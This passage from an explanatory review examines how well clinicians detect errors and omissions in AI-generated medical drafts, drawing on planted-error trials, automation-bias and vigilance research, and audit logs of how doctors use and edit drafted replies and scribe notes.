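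A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 AI-trained physicians six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again put clinically significant errors into the recommendations for three cases, this time for all participants. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy on benchmarks and a coloured accuracy rating for each case, calculated from the judgments of three other language models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). How many errors doctors miss therefore depends partly on what else is on the screen, so a result from one product may not apply to another with a different design.

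### Radiology reports

Radiologists reviewing a draft have an advantage over the physicians in the other experiments because they can check every finding against the images. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested draft review with one board-certified radiologist and two residents. The three readers reported on 20 chest CT scans, starting from either a generated draft or a standard template that describes a normal scan. The researchers used GPT-4 to write the drafts from the original reports and planted one to three errors in half of them, including false and missing findings.

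An independent radiologist then looked for clinically significant errors in the signed reports. Reports that began as generated drafts averaged 0.27 such errors, compared with 0.38 for those that began as templates. The difference was not statistically significant. The median time per report fell from 573 to 435 seconds. Four of the seven authors work part-time for a company that makes radiology AI, and one of them co-founded it.

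These are the most encouraging results for clinician review, but they do not include a detection rate. The readers signed 30 reports that began as generated drafts. If about half of the drafts had planted errors, they contained 15 to 45 errors in total. The average of 0.27 per report works out to eight significant errors in the signed reports, including any that the readers made themselves. The readers must have corrected many of the planted errors, unless most were too minor for the assessor to count. With only three readers, the study could easily have missed a real difference in either direction.

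The software also highlighted any text that described an abnormality, accurate or not. This drew the readers' attention to false findings but not to omitted findings, because the draft had no text about them to highlight.

Relying on one assessor makes the count less certain. In *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025), three radiologists reviewed each report and disagreed substantially about which sentences needed changing and which reports had omissions. If specialists disagree about what counts as an error, a detection rate depends on whose list of errors the researchers use. Planting errors partly solves this problem because the researchers know what they changed.

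*RadMatch* (2026) gives an idea of how well radiologists find errors when that is their only task. Four board-certified radiologists logged every error they found in reports, without knowing which errors the researchers had planted. They logged an average of 2.7 errors per reading in reports with three or four planted errors, and 4.2 in reports with five to seven. They raised few false alarms, logging only three errors in 32 readings of reports without planted errors. If nearly everything they logged was a planted error, they found roughly 70% to 90% of the planted errors in the first group of reports and 60% to 84% in the second.

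The specialists knew they were looking for errors, whereas a clinician in practice is trying to finish a report and move on, so these figures are closer to an upper limit than to a forecast for the clinic. Even so, the specialists left some errors unlogged, though they may have seen some of the planted changes and decided they weren't errors. They also rated 71% of the hallucinations as clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to be significant.

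### Discharge summaries and scribe notes

*Evaluating Hospital Course Summarization by an Electronic Health Record–Based Large Language Model* (Small, Austrian and colleagues, 2025) came closest to testing review of a discharge summary. The study compared two accounts of each of 100 admissions at NYU Langone Health in New York, one written by the patient's clinicians and one by a tool that used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Ten residents studied each patient's record for ten minutes and then had three minutes to improve each account. The researchers did not tell the residents whether clinicians or the tool had written it.

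Senior hospital doctors then compared the edited versions in 200 evaluations. They judged that the physician-drafted version had less invented or erroneous content in 26% of evaluations and that the model-drafted version had less in 9.5%. They saw no difference in 64.5%. Most of the differences were slight. The doctors also rated the model-drafted versions as more complete, so the residents did not end up with worse documents overall.

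Small and colleagues planted no errors and did not count those in the drafts before editing. The residents may have overlooked more errors in the model's drafts, or those drafts may have contained more to begin with. The residents changed 31.5% of the model's text and 44.8% of the physicians' text, which fits either explanation. The hospital planned to follow the study with a randomised trial of note quality and time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’*.

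Research on scribes has focused on the notes rather than the people who check them. *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) ran 142 recorded or scripted consultations through three commercial scribes and audited the resulting 565 notes. AI models proposed possible errors, and other AI reviewers tried to refute each one. At least one error survived in 31.3% of the notes. The errors clustered in allergies, medicines and invented patient identities, and two of the products included physical examinations in notes of telephone calls.

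Fox and colleagues asked two clinicians to judge samples of the alleged errors using the note and transcript. One upheld 20 of 21, and the other upheld all 12. Clinicians can evidently confirm an error when somebody points it out, but a GP signing a note has to find the error without that help.

Fox and colleagues cite a comparison that suggests how much harder that may be. The maker of a scribe had its notes from 385 consultations checked in two ways. An automated reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the notes, while clinicians working without its help flagged errors in 6.2%. The company deliberately chose two methods with different sensitivity, and the automated reviewer may have flagged things that did not matter, so these figures don't show that the clinicians caught only a quarter of the errors. Fox and colleagues also found that changing only the instructions can greatly change such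 counts. The same model upheld 9.3% of a set of alleged errors when given a strict instruction and 79% when given a lenient one.

### The experiments compared

The table includes the studies in which clinicians reviewed drafts or advice. A dash means that the cited account gives no figure.

| Study | Reviewers and task | Errors | Outputs with errors | Time | Errors caught | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
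| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians edited replies to patients | Misspelt medicine, outdated advice, two missed emergencies | 4 of 18 | — | About one third | None |
| Qazi and colleagues | 44 physicians diagnosed written cases | Wrong diagnostic advice | 3 of 6 in one group | 75 minutes for six cases | No rate; reasoning scores 14 points lower | Physicians with sound advice |
| *Mitigating Automation Bias* | 72 physicians diagnosed written cases | Wrong diagnostic advice | 3 of 6 | — | No rate; accuracy cues raised scores by 7.6 points | Physicians with the same advice but no cues |
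| Acosta and colleagues | 3 radiology readers edited chest CT reports | False and missing findings | Half | Readers took a median of 435 seconds per report | No rate; 0.27 significant errors left per report | Standard template, with 0.38 errors left |
| *RadMatch* | 4 radiologists logged errors in reports | Errors planned as clinically significant | Up to 7 errors in a report | — | Roughly 60% to 90% in reports with three or more errors | None |
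| Small and colleagues | 10 residents edited accounts of hospital stays | None planted | Not counted | 3 minutes each, after 10 minutes with the record | No rate; more invented or erroneous content left | Accounts by physicians |

The figures in the second-to-last column cannot be meaningfully averaged because the clinicians had different tasks. The radiologists in *RadMatch* had to find errors, the physicians in Biro's experiment had to reply to patients, and the physicians in the diagnostic trials could ignore the AI.

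### How test conditions affect the results

Researchers usually plant errors in experiments more often than dangerous errors occur in practice. Planted errors affected 22% of the drafts in Biro's experiment and half of the recommendations or reports in several others, whereas the oncologists considered about 7% of GPT-4's drafts a risk for severe harm or death. A reviewer who has just found one error has a reason to look for the next, so frequent errors probably make detection rates higher in experiments than in clinics.

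That argument is weaker when all errors are counted. In the audit, 31.3% of scribe notes had a verified error, which is higher than the share of erroneous drafts in Biro's experiment. The figure is still 24.8% without the invented identities and dates, which a scribe connected to the patient's record might have avoided. But the audit counted many kinds of important error, not only those that could injure someone. A GP may correct small mistakes all day and still go months without seeing a draft that misses an emergency.

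Reviewers in simulations don't know the patient, so they probably catch fewer errors than they would in practice. A doctor who had treated the child with ketoacidosis might already know about the diabetes. Knowing the patient helps less with a misspelt medicine or outdated vaccination advice, which any doctor could notice. Even for those errors, at least 13 of the 20 physicians failed to make an adequate correction.

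People tend to take more care when they know researchers are watching, so clinicians probably catch more errors when observed. The effect may be especially strong among volunteers who have just finished a course on the weaknesses of AI. Participants also know that nobody will be hurt if they miss something, which could make them less careful than with a real patient. The net effect could go either way, but a trial that is openly about AI seems more likely to overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

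Time limits also vary. Physicians in the Qazi trial had an average of twelve and a half minutes per case, more than many have for a whole consultation, so their results may be better than they would be in a clinic. Small and colleagues acknowledge that their three-minute limit may have been too strict and let more errors through.

The errors researchers choose to plant can raise or lower the measured detection rate, because obvious mistakes are easier to catch than subtle ones. With four different errors, Biro and colleagues might have measured a rate of 20% or 60% in the same physicians. Small samples also make every estimate less precise, but they don't bias it in a particular direction.

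Most of the studies used models that are now several generations old. The model's age matters less when researchers write the errors themselves, but newer models' errors are rarer and probably harder to catch.

Nobody has measured the size of these effects, so no one can correct the figure of one third for them. The figure is a reasonable starting estimate for serious errors in replies to patients. For other documents, it is little more than a reason not to assume that clinicians catch 90% of errors.

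### Hallucinations and omissions

Omissions should be harder to catch than hallucinations, because nothing in the draft points to them. They are also common in audits of unreviewed drafts. Stanford University (2026) reports that physicians giving feedback on 100 generated discharge summaries noted omissions in 25%, inaccuracies in 20% and hallucinations in 2%. One summary recorded that a patient had switched from intravenous to oral antibiotics but left out that the treatment was already complete and that the tablets were a precaution for an unrelated condition. A physician thought this omission could cause moderate harm, although independent reviewers saw no risk.

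*Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* collected 147 sets of comments from ten physicians, who reported omissions more often than hallucinations. One hallucination was serious. The summary described the narrowing of a patient's heart valve as "severe" when the record called it "moderate".

Physicians giving this feedback can report only the errors they noticed. If omissions are harder to notice, the true share of summaries with omissions is higher than 25%. A physician who overlooks a missing diagnosis when reviewing a draft may overlook it again when filling in a feedback form.

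The experiments have not confirmed that reviewers catch fewer omissions than other errors. In Biro's experiment, five of the 20 physicians caught the missed ketoacidosis, which Medical Economics calls an omission, and at most seven caught any one of the other errors. A difference of two physicians could easily be chance. Physicians caught the misspelt medicine little or no more often than the omission, even though the misspelling was visible on the screen. None of the four errors clearly tested whether physicians notice an invented fact about a patient.

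The other studies don't settle the question either. Acosta and colleagues planted both false and missing findings but did not report how many of each the readers corrected. In *RadMatch*, 57% of the errors that radiologists logged were hallucinations and 9% were omissions, but that may just reflect the mix of errors the researchers planted. Small and colleagues found that the model's edited accounts had more invented or erroneous content than the physicians' accounts but were more complete, so omissions were the smaller problem there.

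Physicians also leave findings out of their own reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, includes a large study of chest X-rays. Evaluators in that study judged that findings were missing in 18.5% of assessments of AI reports and 17.8% of assessments of radiologists' reports. A reviewer who tends to miss a finding in her own reports may well accept a draft that omits it.

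A separate detection rate for omissions would be valuable because estimates of how common they are vary widely. Omissions made up between 54% and 86% of errors in the earlier scribe audits that Fox and colleagues compared, but only 23.1% in their own. No experiment has measured how often clinicians catch each type of error in scribe notes, but suppose they catch 60% of invented or wrong statements and 10% of omissions. They would then catch 25% of all errors if omissions were 70% of the total, and about 49% if omissions were 23%. A manufacturer that tested its reviewers mainly with invented statements could therefore report nearly twice the detection rate that a clinic would get from the same reviewers.

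## Why do reviewers miss errors?

Conscientious clinicians can miss errors for reasons that psychologists have studied since the 1940s in radar operators, pilots and radiologists. They may rely too much on the draft, stop expecting errors because they rarely see any, or run short of time. Few of the experiments used generated text, so how far each result applies to clinical notes is a matter of judgment.

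### Trust in the suggestion

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the BI-RADS scale, which records how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

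| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The radiologists gave a wrong rating about a fifth of the time even when the suggestion was right, so they were not simply copying it. But wrong suggestions still misled the very experienced group more than half the time.

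The AI was simulated, and its error rate of 12 in 40 was far higher than that of systems in clinical use, as Sánchez points out. No patient's care depended on the answers. The trade publication Diagnostic Imaging adds that the researchers did not compare these results with readings done without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate even without bad advice, so the advice may not account for the whole fall from 79.7% to 19.8%.

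The result probably applies best to suggested diagnoses. Rating a mammogram requires judgment, and a radiologist who is unsure between two categories has some reason to listen to a second opinion. A GP who has just prescribed 15 mg of a steroid and reads a note that gives the dose as 50 mg has much less reason to defer to it.

The effect seems to occur with human advice as well. Sánchez describes an experiment in which researchers gave physicians the same incorrect advice and attributed it either to an AI system or to a human expert. The physicians' accuracy suffered to a similar extent in both cases. This makes it less reassuring to compare a generated draft to a trainee's letter, because a senior doctor may defer too readily to both.

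Experiments in simulated cockpits have compared people working with and without an automated aid, which the mammography study did not do. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes a study in which 80 students kept a simulated aircraft on target while watching gauges and a map. Half of them had an aid that announced events and told them how to respond. The aid did not announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six, while students without it missed an average of 0.18.

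The aid also gave six wrong instructions, and the students followed 3.92 of them on average. The gauges and map contradicted those instructions, and the experimenters had told the students that these displays were always accurate. The students with the aid still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. An aid can raise average performance while causing errors that people working alone would hardly ever make.

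The students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, yet they still missed many of the events it left out. If doctors behave the same way, a banner saying that AI can make mistakes will do little to help them catch errors, because they can believe the banner and still rely on the draft. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the monitoring made more errors of both kinds.

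Doctors reading notes are doing a very different task from undergraduates steering with a joystick, but they also divide their attention, for example when a GP reads a draft while the next patient comes in. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of the research, concludes that both experts and novices monitor automation poorly when other tasks compete for their attention.

### When errors are rare

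During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers searching for German submarines in the Bay of Biscay missed more of them the longer they watched their screens. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in single steps and look for an occasional double step. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter written for a study of tank crews, reports that detection fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session, a pattern called the vigilance decrement.

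The vigilance decrement may not carry over well to clinical notes. Mackworth's signal could disappear while the watcher looked away, whereas a draft stays on the screen until the clinician signs it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws the same distinction between classic vigilance tasks and medical images. The results for complex tasks also conflict. One experiment with three displays found a decline from the first signal onwards. Others, with up to 36 sources of signals, found little or no decline over several hours, although participants missed signals throughout.

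A related finding applies better here. People miss more targets when targets are rare, even with unlimited time to look. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment in which people missed 7% of targets when 50% of displays contained one, 16% when 10% did, and 30% when 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this in a working breast screening service. Over nine months, they added 100 old mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the ordinary workload of 14 radiologists. They added them slowly enough that cancers still made up only about 1% of what the radiologists read. Later, six of the radiologists read the same 100 cases in one sitting of about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

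The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, so those tumours were plainly visible to people who expected to find cancer.

Apart from the frequency of cancer, the two settings differed in that the laboratory readers had no patients waiting and knew they were being tested. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should if anything have been higher in the clinic, where the cases appeared to belong to real patients. They also acknowledge that a cleaner experiment is impossible, since no clinic could raise its share of cancers to 50% without the staff noticing. Even if other differences explain part of the gap, the comparison is a reason for caution about experiments on generated drafts, in which researchers typically put errors into a fifth to a half of what the reviewers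 see.

Finding frequent errors does not seem to keep people alert to rare ones, so reviewers of scribe notes may still have this problem, even though the audit in the previous section found errors in nearly a third of the notes. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game with 78 kinds of forbidden item. Players spotted 92% of items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Similarly, a GP could correct misspelt names all morning and be no more likely to notice that a note has left out an ulcer.

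### Why a more accurate product hides its errors better

Reviewers miss errors partly because they learn how often to expect them. Researchers distinguish between how well a watcher can tell signals from background and how much evidence she wants before she reports one. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, detection often declines over a watch because watchers start to want more evidence, perhaps because they have learned how rare signals are. The radiologists' results fit this account, since they also raised fewer false alarms in the clinic than in the laboratory (20% against 27%), though that difference could be due to chance.

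The same reasoning applies to a clinician who decides, draft by draft, whether to go back to the record. Suppose that each draft gives her an impression of how suspicious it looks. Erroneous drafts look more suspicious on average, but the two kinds overlap. Let p be the share of drafts with an error, L the loss from letting an error through and C the cost of checking a draft that turns out to be correct. Checking is worthwhile when

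(probability of this impression if the draft is wrong) ÷ (probability if it is right) > ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (C ÷ L)

As p falls, the right-hand side grows, so a draft has to look worse before it is worth checking. To turn this into a detection rate, assume that the impressions follow two normal curves of equal width, with centres d standard deviations apart, and that a check always finds the error. Then

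detection rate = Φ(d/2 − ln[((1 − p)/p) × (C/L)] ÷ d)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z. The table takes d = 2, treats a missed error as 49 times as costly as a needless check, and follows 10,000 drafts.

| Error rate | Errors | Detection rate | Errors missed | Correct drafts checked needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 200 | 84% | 32 | 1,555 |
| 0.5% | 50 | 62% | 19 | 443 |
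| 0.1% | 10 | 31% | 7 | 61 |

The reviewers in the top and bottom rows are equally good at spotting errors and care equally about harm. The one in the bottom row checks less because errors are too rare for more checking to be worth the effort. Patients are still better off with the better software, but by less than its error rate suggests, because errors fall twentyfold from top to bottom while missed errors fall less than fivefold.

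Improving a model may also remove the obvious errors first, leaving those that look more like correct text. That would reduce d. If the model with an error rate of 0.5% had a d of 1 instead of 2, reviewers would detect only 18% of its 50 errors. The other 41 would stay in the record, compared with 32 for the worse model.

People adjust less than the formula implies. With d = 3 and equal costs for both kinds of mistake, the formula reproduces the laboratory searchers' 7% miss rate when half the displays held a target. It predicts that they would miss 22% of targets when 10% of displays held one and 51% when 1% did, but they missed 16% and 30%. The table therefore probably exaggerates how far detection falls as errors become rarer, and nobody has measured the fall for clinical drafts. There is still good evidence that detection falls, which matters to a manufacturer that tests reviewers on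 one version of its software and assumes the same detection rate for the next.

### Working against the clock

The controlled evidence on time pressure, which seems the most obvious cause of missed errors, is less clear than one would expect. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images of tissue. The experts first worked alone, then at least two weeks later judged the same images with estimates from a working AI model, which was accurate on about half of them. In each round, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown.

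The researchers called an estimate correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value, 25% being a threshold for a type of DNA test. They counted how often experts who had been right on their own switched to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice.

| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI, in percentage points | 11.7 | 12.2 |
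| Correct judgments overturned after wrong advice | 19 of 280 assessments | 19 of 280 assessments |
| Average error in those overturned cases, in percentage points | 19.4 | 27.8 |

Wrong AI advice overturned the experts' correct judgments equally often with and without time pressure. Their average accuracy improved with AI in both conditions, and the AI seemed to reduce the effect of time pressure. The experts mostly stayed on their own side of the threshold when the model's estimate fell on the other side, whether or not the model was right. Time pressure made the overturned estimates about eight points worse, although each average comes from only 19 cases.

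Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) later analysed the same experiment in *Stuck on Suggestions*, measuring how far each expert moved from their original estimate towards the model's. On a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption), the average was 0.48 without the countdown and 0.54 with it. The experts relied on the advice slightly more under time pressure, but not enough to produce more wrong decisions in a sample of this size. Rosbach and colleagues note that some earlier studies found people rely on automation more under time pressure, while others found they rely on it less.

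The overall rate of 7% (38 overturned judgments in 560) is not directly comparable with the mammography results, though it looks less severe. The 560 assessments include all the cases in which the model was right and all those in which the expert was wrong from the start, while Dratsch and colleagues counted only cases with wrong advice. The 7% may also include some ordinary inconsistency, because no group judged the images twice without AI, and pathologists are known to vary widely on this task.

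Time pressure probably impairs the review of generated notes more than it impairs the pathologists' task. Ten seconds is enough to look at a patch of tissue and name a percentage, but not to compare a discharge summary with a week of records. Hurried pathologists give advice slightly more weight, but clinicians in a hurry may not look at the evidence at all. Rosbach and colleagues caution that pressure in practice comes from the volume of cases, not from a countdown. An experiment that varied the number of drafts waiting for a signature would be more informative for clinical software, but none appears to exist.

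### What generated text adds

Reviewers may miss errors in generated text because a language model states an invented finding as fluently as a real one. With dictation software, a misspelling or broken sentence used to warn the reader that something had gone wrong. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) asserts in an issue brief that the confident tone of hallucinations makes them difficult to detect without careful review. Sánchez finds the idea plausible but identified no study that tested it directly. A simple experiment would plant the same errors in polished and clumsy versions of a note and compare how many errors reviewers find in each.

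It is also a conjecture that plausible detail makes reviewers miss errors. "No headache or visual disturbance" is hard to spot because a careful GP would have written the same about a patient with those symptoms. AHRQ suggests that clinicians scrutinise an output less when it agrees with what they already suspect, which would make such a line less likely to be corrected than an odd one. Although the general tendency to favour confirming information is well established, its effect on reviewers of generated notes is not.

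The evidence on omissions is better, though it comes from other kinds of software. The students in the simulated cockpit missed far more events when they had an aid that failed to announce them. Sánchez reports a similar result in ten breast-screening readers from Britain's NHS, who interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without AI and 39% with it. The study was small and deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong, but it compared the same readers under both conditions.

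In both experiments, participants could still see the omitted item on a gauge or in an image. A note that leaves out a bleeding ulcer gives the clinician less evidence of the omission, so the effect may be stronger in generated text.

The GP may also forget parts of the conversation. People remember information better when they have produced it themselves than when they have only read it. AHRQ suggests that clinicians who use scribes may therefore recall less about their patients, though nobody seems to have tested this with scribes. The GP's memory of the conversation is one of the few checks that could expose the wrong steroid dose, so a scribe that weakened it would make the error harder to catch.

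### Is vigilance worth relying on?

*The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark* (Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter, 2024), a commentary in the medical journal JAMA, argues that human vigilance is too unreliable to keep AI in health care safe. It proposes designing systems to make vigilance more effective, instead of assuming that it will work. The experiments support this argument by showing that even skilled people who know the machine can be wrong lapse in predictable ways. They lapse most when errors are rare, which is what every manufacturer is trying to achieve.

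AHRQ also notes that hospitals buy these tools to relieve clinicians of work, but clinicians may have to check less carefully to get that relief. According to a BMJ article (2026), the people now expected to oversee AI are already working "at the limits of time and attention".

The opposing case is that vigilance can be improved, and expertise, accountability and training all seem to help. When the advice was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave correct ratings more than twice as often as inexperienced ones. In the pathology experiment, experts with more years of practice also shifted their estimates less towards the model's. Noyes recalls in a short history of the field that Mackworth himself improved detection with shorter spells of work, breaks and feedback.

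*Decision Making In A High-Tech World* reports that students and commercial pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But when Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some pilots accountable in an experiment, it had no significant effect. Only the pilots' own sense of accountability was associated with better performance. The researchers found that link by looking back through the data, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. A contract that makes doctors responsible for every note resembles the imposed accountability, which had no significant effect on the pilots.

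Skitka tested training in a second study with 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The experimenters told one group that they could verify the aid's instructions and another that they must. They taught a third group about automation bias and the errors it causes, and told them to verify too. The three groups followed an average of 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions. Only the third group did significantly better. Neither adding the word "Verify" to each instruction nor having a second crew member made a difference.

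This experiment is the closest parallel to telling clinicians that they must review every draft, and the bare instruction had no reliable effect. Teaching people why they fail did help. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* states that training cannot prevent automation bias, which is hard to reconcile with this result unless "prevent" means "eliminate". The trained students still followed 43% of the wrong instructions, and training did not reduce omissions. Wrong advice also misled the AI-trained physicians in the Pakistani trial, but the trial had no untrained group to show whether they would have done worse without training.

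The best evidence against pessimism about clinician review comes from outside these experiments. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women in which radiologists using AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened, compared with 5.0 under standard double reading. Cancers that surfaced between screening rounds were no more common with AI. The combination of reader and software worked well even though cancer is rare in screening and these radiologists were as open to automation bias as any others.

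But the trial measured how well the software and radiologists together found cancer, not how often radiologists caught the software's mistakes. The task was also unusually easy to supervise. Software that marks a suspicious region shows the radiologist where to look, and she can inspect it with little effort. Sánchez suggests that this may be why AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis, where checking a conclusion takes much the same reasoning as reaching it. Most generated notes don't show the reviewer where to look, even though any sentence could be wrong.

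Adler-Milstein and colleagues make the stronger argument where vigilance is the main protection against a serious error. Experience and training reduce misses, but reviewers who had them still left roughly half of the wrong suggestions uncorrected in these experiments, and a manufacturer cannot count on every reviewer having either. The evidence does not support giving up on review, since people rejected a good deal of bad advice in every study. It does suggest that urging clinicians to be careful is mostly wasted effort, especially for omissions, which none of Skitka's instructions, prompts or extra crew members reduced.

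## How much do clinicians check in daily work, and is the result better than unaided work?

Clinicians in most live pilots discard more than half of the drafted replies to patients, and they edit most scribe notes before signing them. But the logs record only what clinicians changed, so they don't show how much clinicians checked. In small tests, reviewed drafts have matched or beaten clinician-written documents on overall quality, although in one test they contained more invented or erroneous content. No published study appears to have compared the error rate in signed scribe notes with the rate in notes clinicians wrote unaided.

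### Drafted replies that clinicians don't use

*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) analysed audit logs for 75 health professionals at a large New York health system between October 2023 and August 2024. They used 19.4% of the AI-drafted responses. Use rose from 12% to 20% after changes to the model's instructions, especially among physicians.

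Low use of drafts can be a sign of scrutiny. A doctor who reads a draft, sees that it misjudges the problem and writes her own reply has reviewed it properly. But the log looks the same when a doctor ignores a draft because the last ten were too long. Use rose in New York as the instructions improved, which suggests that poor drafts were part of the reason for low use, since clinicians are unlikely to have become less careful at the same time. Use also depended on taste, as physicians preferred shorter drafts and support staff preferred more empathetic ones. The software drafted replies to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so any measure of use that includes those drafts will be low regardless of their quality.

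To tell whether clinicians are checking drafts for errors, researchers would need to know whether they discard bad drafts more often than good ones. Suppose 70 of 1,000 drafts are dangerous, the same 7% rate that oncologists found in GPT-4's replies. If clinicians use a fifth of the drafts regardless of content, they send 14 dangerous ones among 200, which is still 7%. Patients receive fewer dangerous drafts only because they receive fewer drafts. If clinicians are screening for errors, the dangerous share of the drafts they use should be well below 7%, but the published logs don't include that figure.

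Use of drafts varies widely between hospitals. The systematic review by Hu and colleagues includes American pilots in which clinicians used 12%, 17.5% and 20% of drafts. In the pilot with 17.5% use, the figure reached 35.8% at a follow-up that added nurses, but clinicians used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. In a Dutch hospital, clinicians started from the draft for 58% of messages, according to *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*. Physicians who kept more than a tenth of a draft kept 86% of it on average.

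The Dutch clinicians composed replies faster when they used a draft, but they took longer to read before acting, so their total time in the inbox hardly changed. An earlier study of 122 physicians in San Diego, *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, also found longer reading times, along with longer replies and no change in reply time. The longer reading times could come from careful checking or from having more text to read.

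The largest analysis, from Dartmouth, covers 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their primary care physicians. The researchers built a tool that estimates how much editing a generated draft needs by comparing it with what clinicians would write. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* reports that physicians may spend longer correcting a draft than writing a reply themselves. This is a forecast based on the amount of editing, because the team has left timing doctors at work to a later study. Tim Burdick, a family doctor and co-author, says colleagues save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He thinks a doctor who has to change three quarters of a draft might be faster starting from scratch, and guesses that the benefit becomes substantial when doctors edit less than 30% of it.

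The estimate can miss errors of omission, as one of Dartmouth's examples shows. A 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux wrote that she was constantly nauseous. The draft reply suggested that the medication might call for some changes to her diet. Her physician deleted this and asked whether she could be pregnant. A doctor could read that draft closely, find nothing false in it and send it, because the fault was a missing question. Drafts that clearly need a complete rewrite take more work but are probably safer, because doctors are less likely to send them as written.

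### What clinicians change in scribe notes

The University of California, Davis, ran an AI scribe pilot in July and August 2024 in which 31 volunteer physicians produced 7,545 notes. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports the vendor's editing figures for 960 of them. Physicians changed a median of 9.0% of the words and left 143 notes (14.9%) unedited. Individual physicians' averages ranged from 1.9% to 69.3% of words changed.

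The physicians also assessed 356 of their own drafts for errors, usually on the day of the visit. They reported omissions in 18%, hallucinations in 11.5%, and real information that the software had wrongly included or attributed in 9.3%. They thought 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it, such as a wrong medication dose in the plan. These rates describe drafts before review and include only the errors the physicians noticed.

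A physician may have read a note and left it unedited because the draft was correct. The physicians had no concerns about 68% of the drafts they assessed, so a careful doctor could have left about two thirds of her notes unedited. The editing figures don't show whether the 143 unedited notes were typical of all drafts, in which case about eight entered the record with a potentially serious error, or whether physicians left only sound drafts unedited, in which case none did.

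*Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how heavily they edited their drafts. Most were moderate editors who left 5.5% of note sections unchanged, 28 rewrote their drafts extensively, and four left every section unchanged. If 32% of drafts give a careful reader some cause for concern, as at Davis, the chance of ten sound drafts in a row is about 2% (0.68¹⁰). Unless those four clinicians used the scribe for only a few visits or received much better drafts than their colleagues, they probably signed some notes containing errors.

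The number of edits is not a reliable count of errors either. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, examined 200 edited notes from 73 clinicians at the University of California, Irvine. They divided the changes into 713 units, some of which involved more than one kind of content. Tests, procedures and orders appeared in 40.0% of the units, symptoms in 30.3%, medication in 27.3% and diagnoses in 25.9%. Changes of tone or expressed certainty were much rarer. In one example, a clinician changed a dose of the epilepsy drug Keppra from "one pump" to 500 mg. Clinicians do correct clinical content, but the researchers chose only notes with edits, so the sample cannot show what clinicians overlooked.

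Many changes add information that the software never had. Jeong, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Feedback*, used language models to sort the edits to the assessment and plan sections of 30,000 notes from a commercial scribe. They estimate that over 45% of the edited notes contained at least one change that the scribe's inputs did not support. For instance, a doctor might add a laboratory result that arrived after the visit, which improves the note but doesn't mean she caught a mistake.

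Clinicians also edit notes to satisfy insurers and lawyers. Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 clinicians at Irvine for *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*. The clinicians described dangerous mix-ups, such as an AI scribe that assigned a spouse's transplant to the patient. But 25 of the 30 also described edits to meet billing, legal or evidentiary standards. One had learned to write "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling the disease out, as protection in case the patient turned out to have it. A count of the words doctors changed would not distinguish this edit from the transplant correction.

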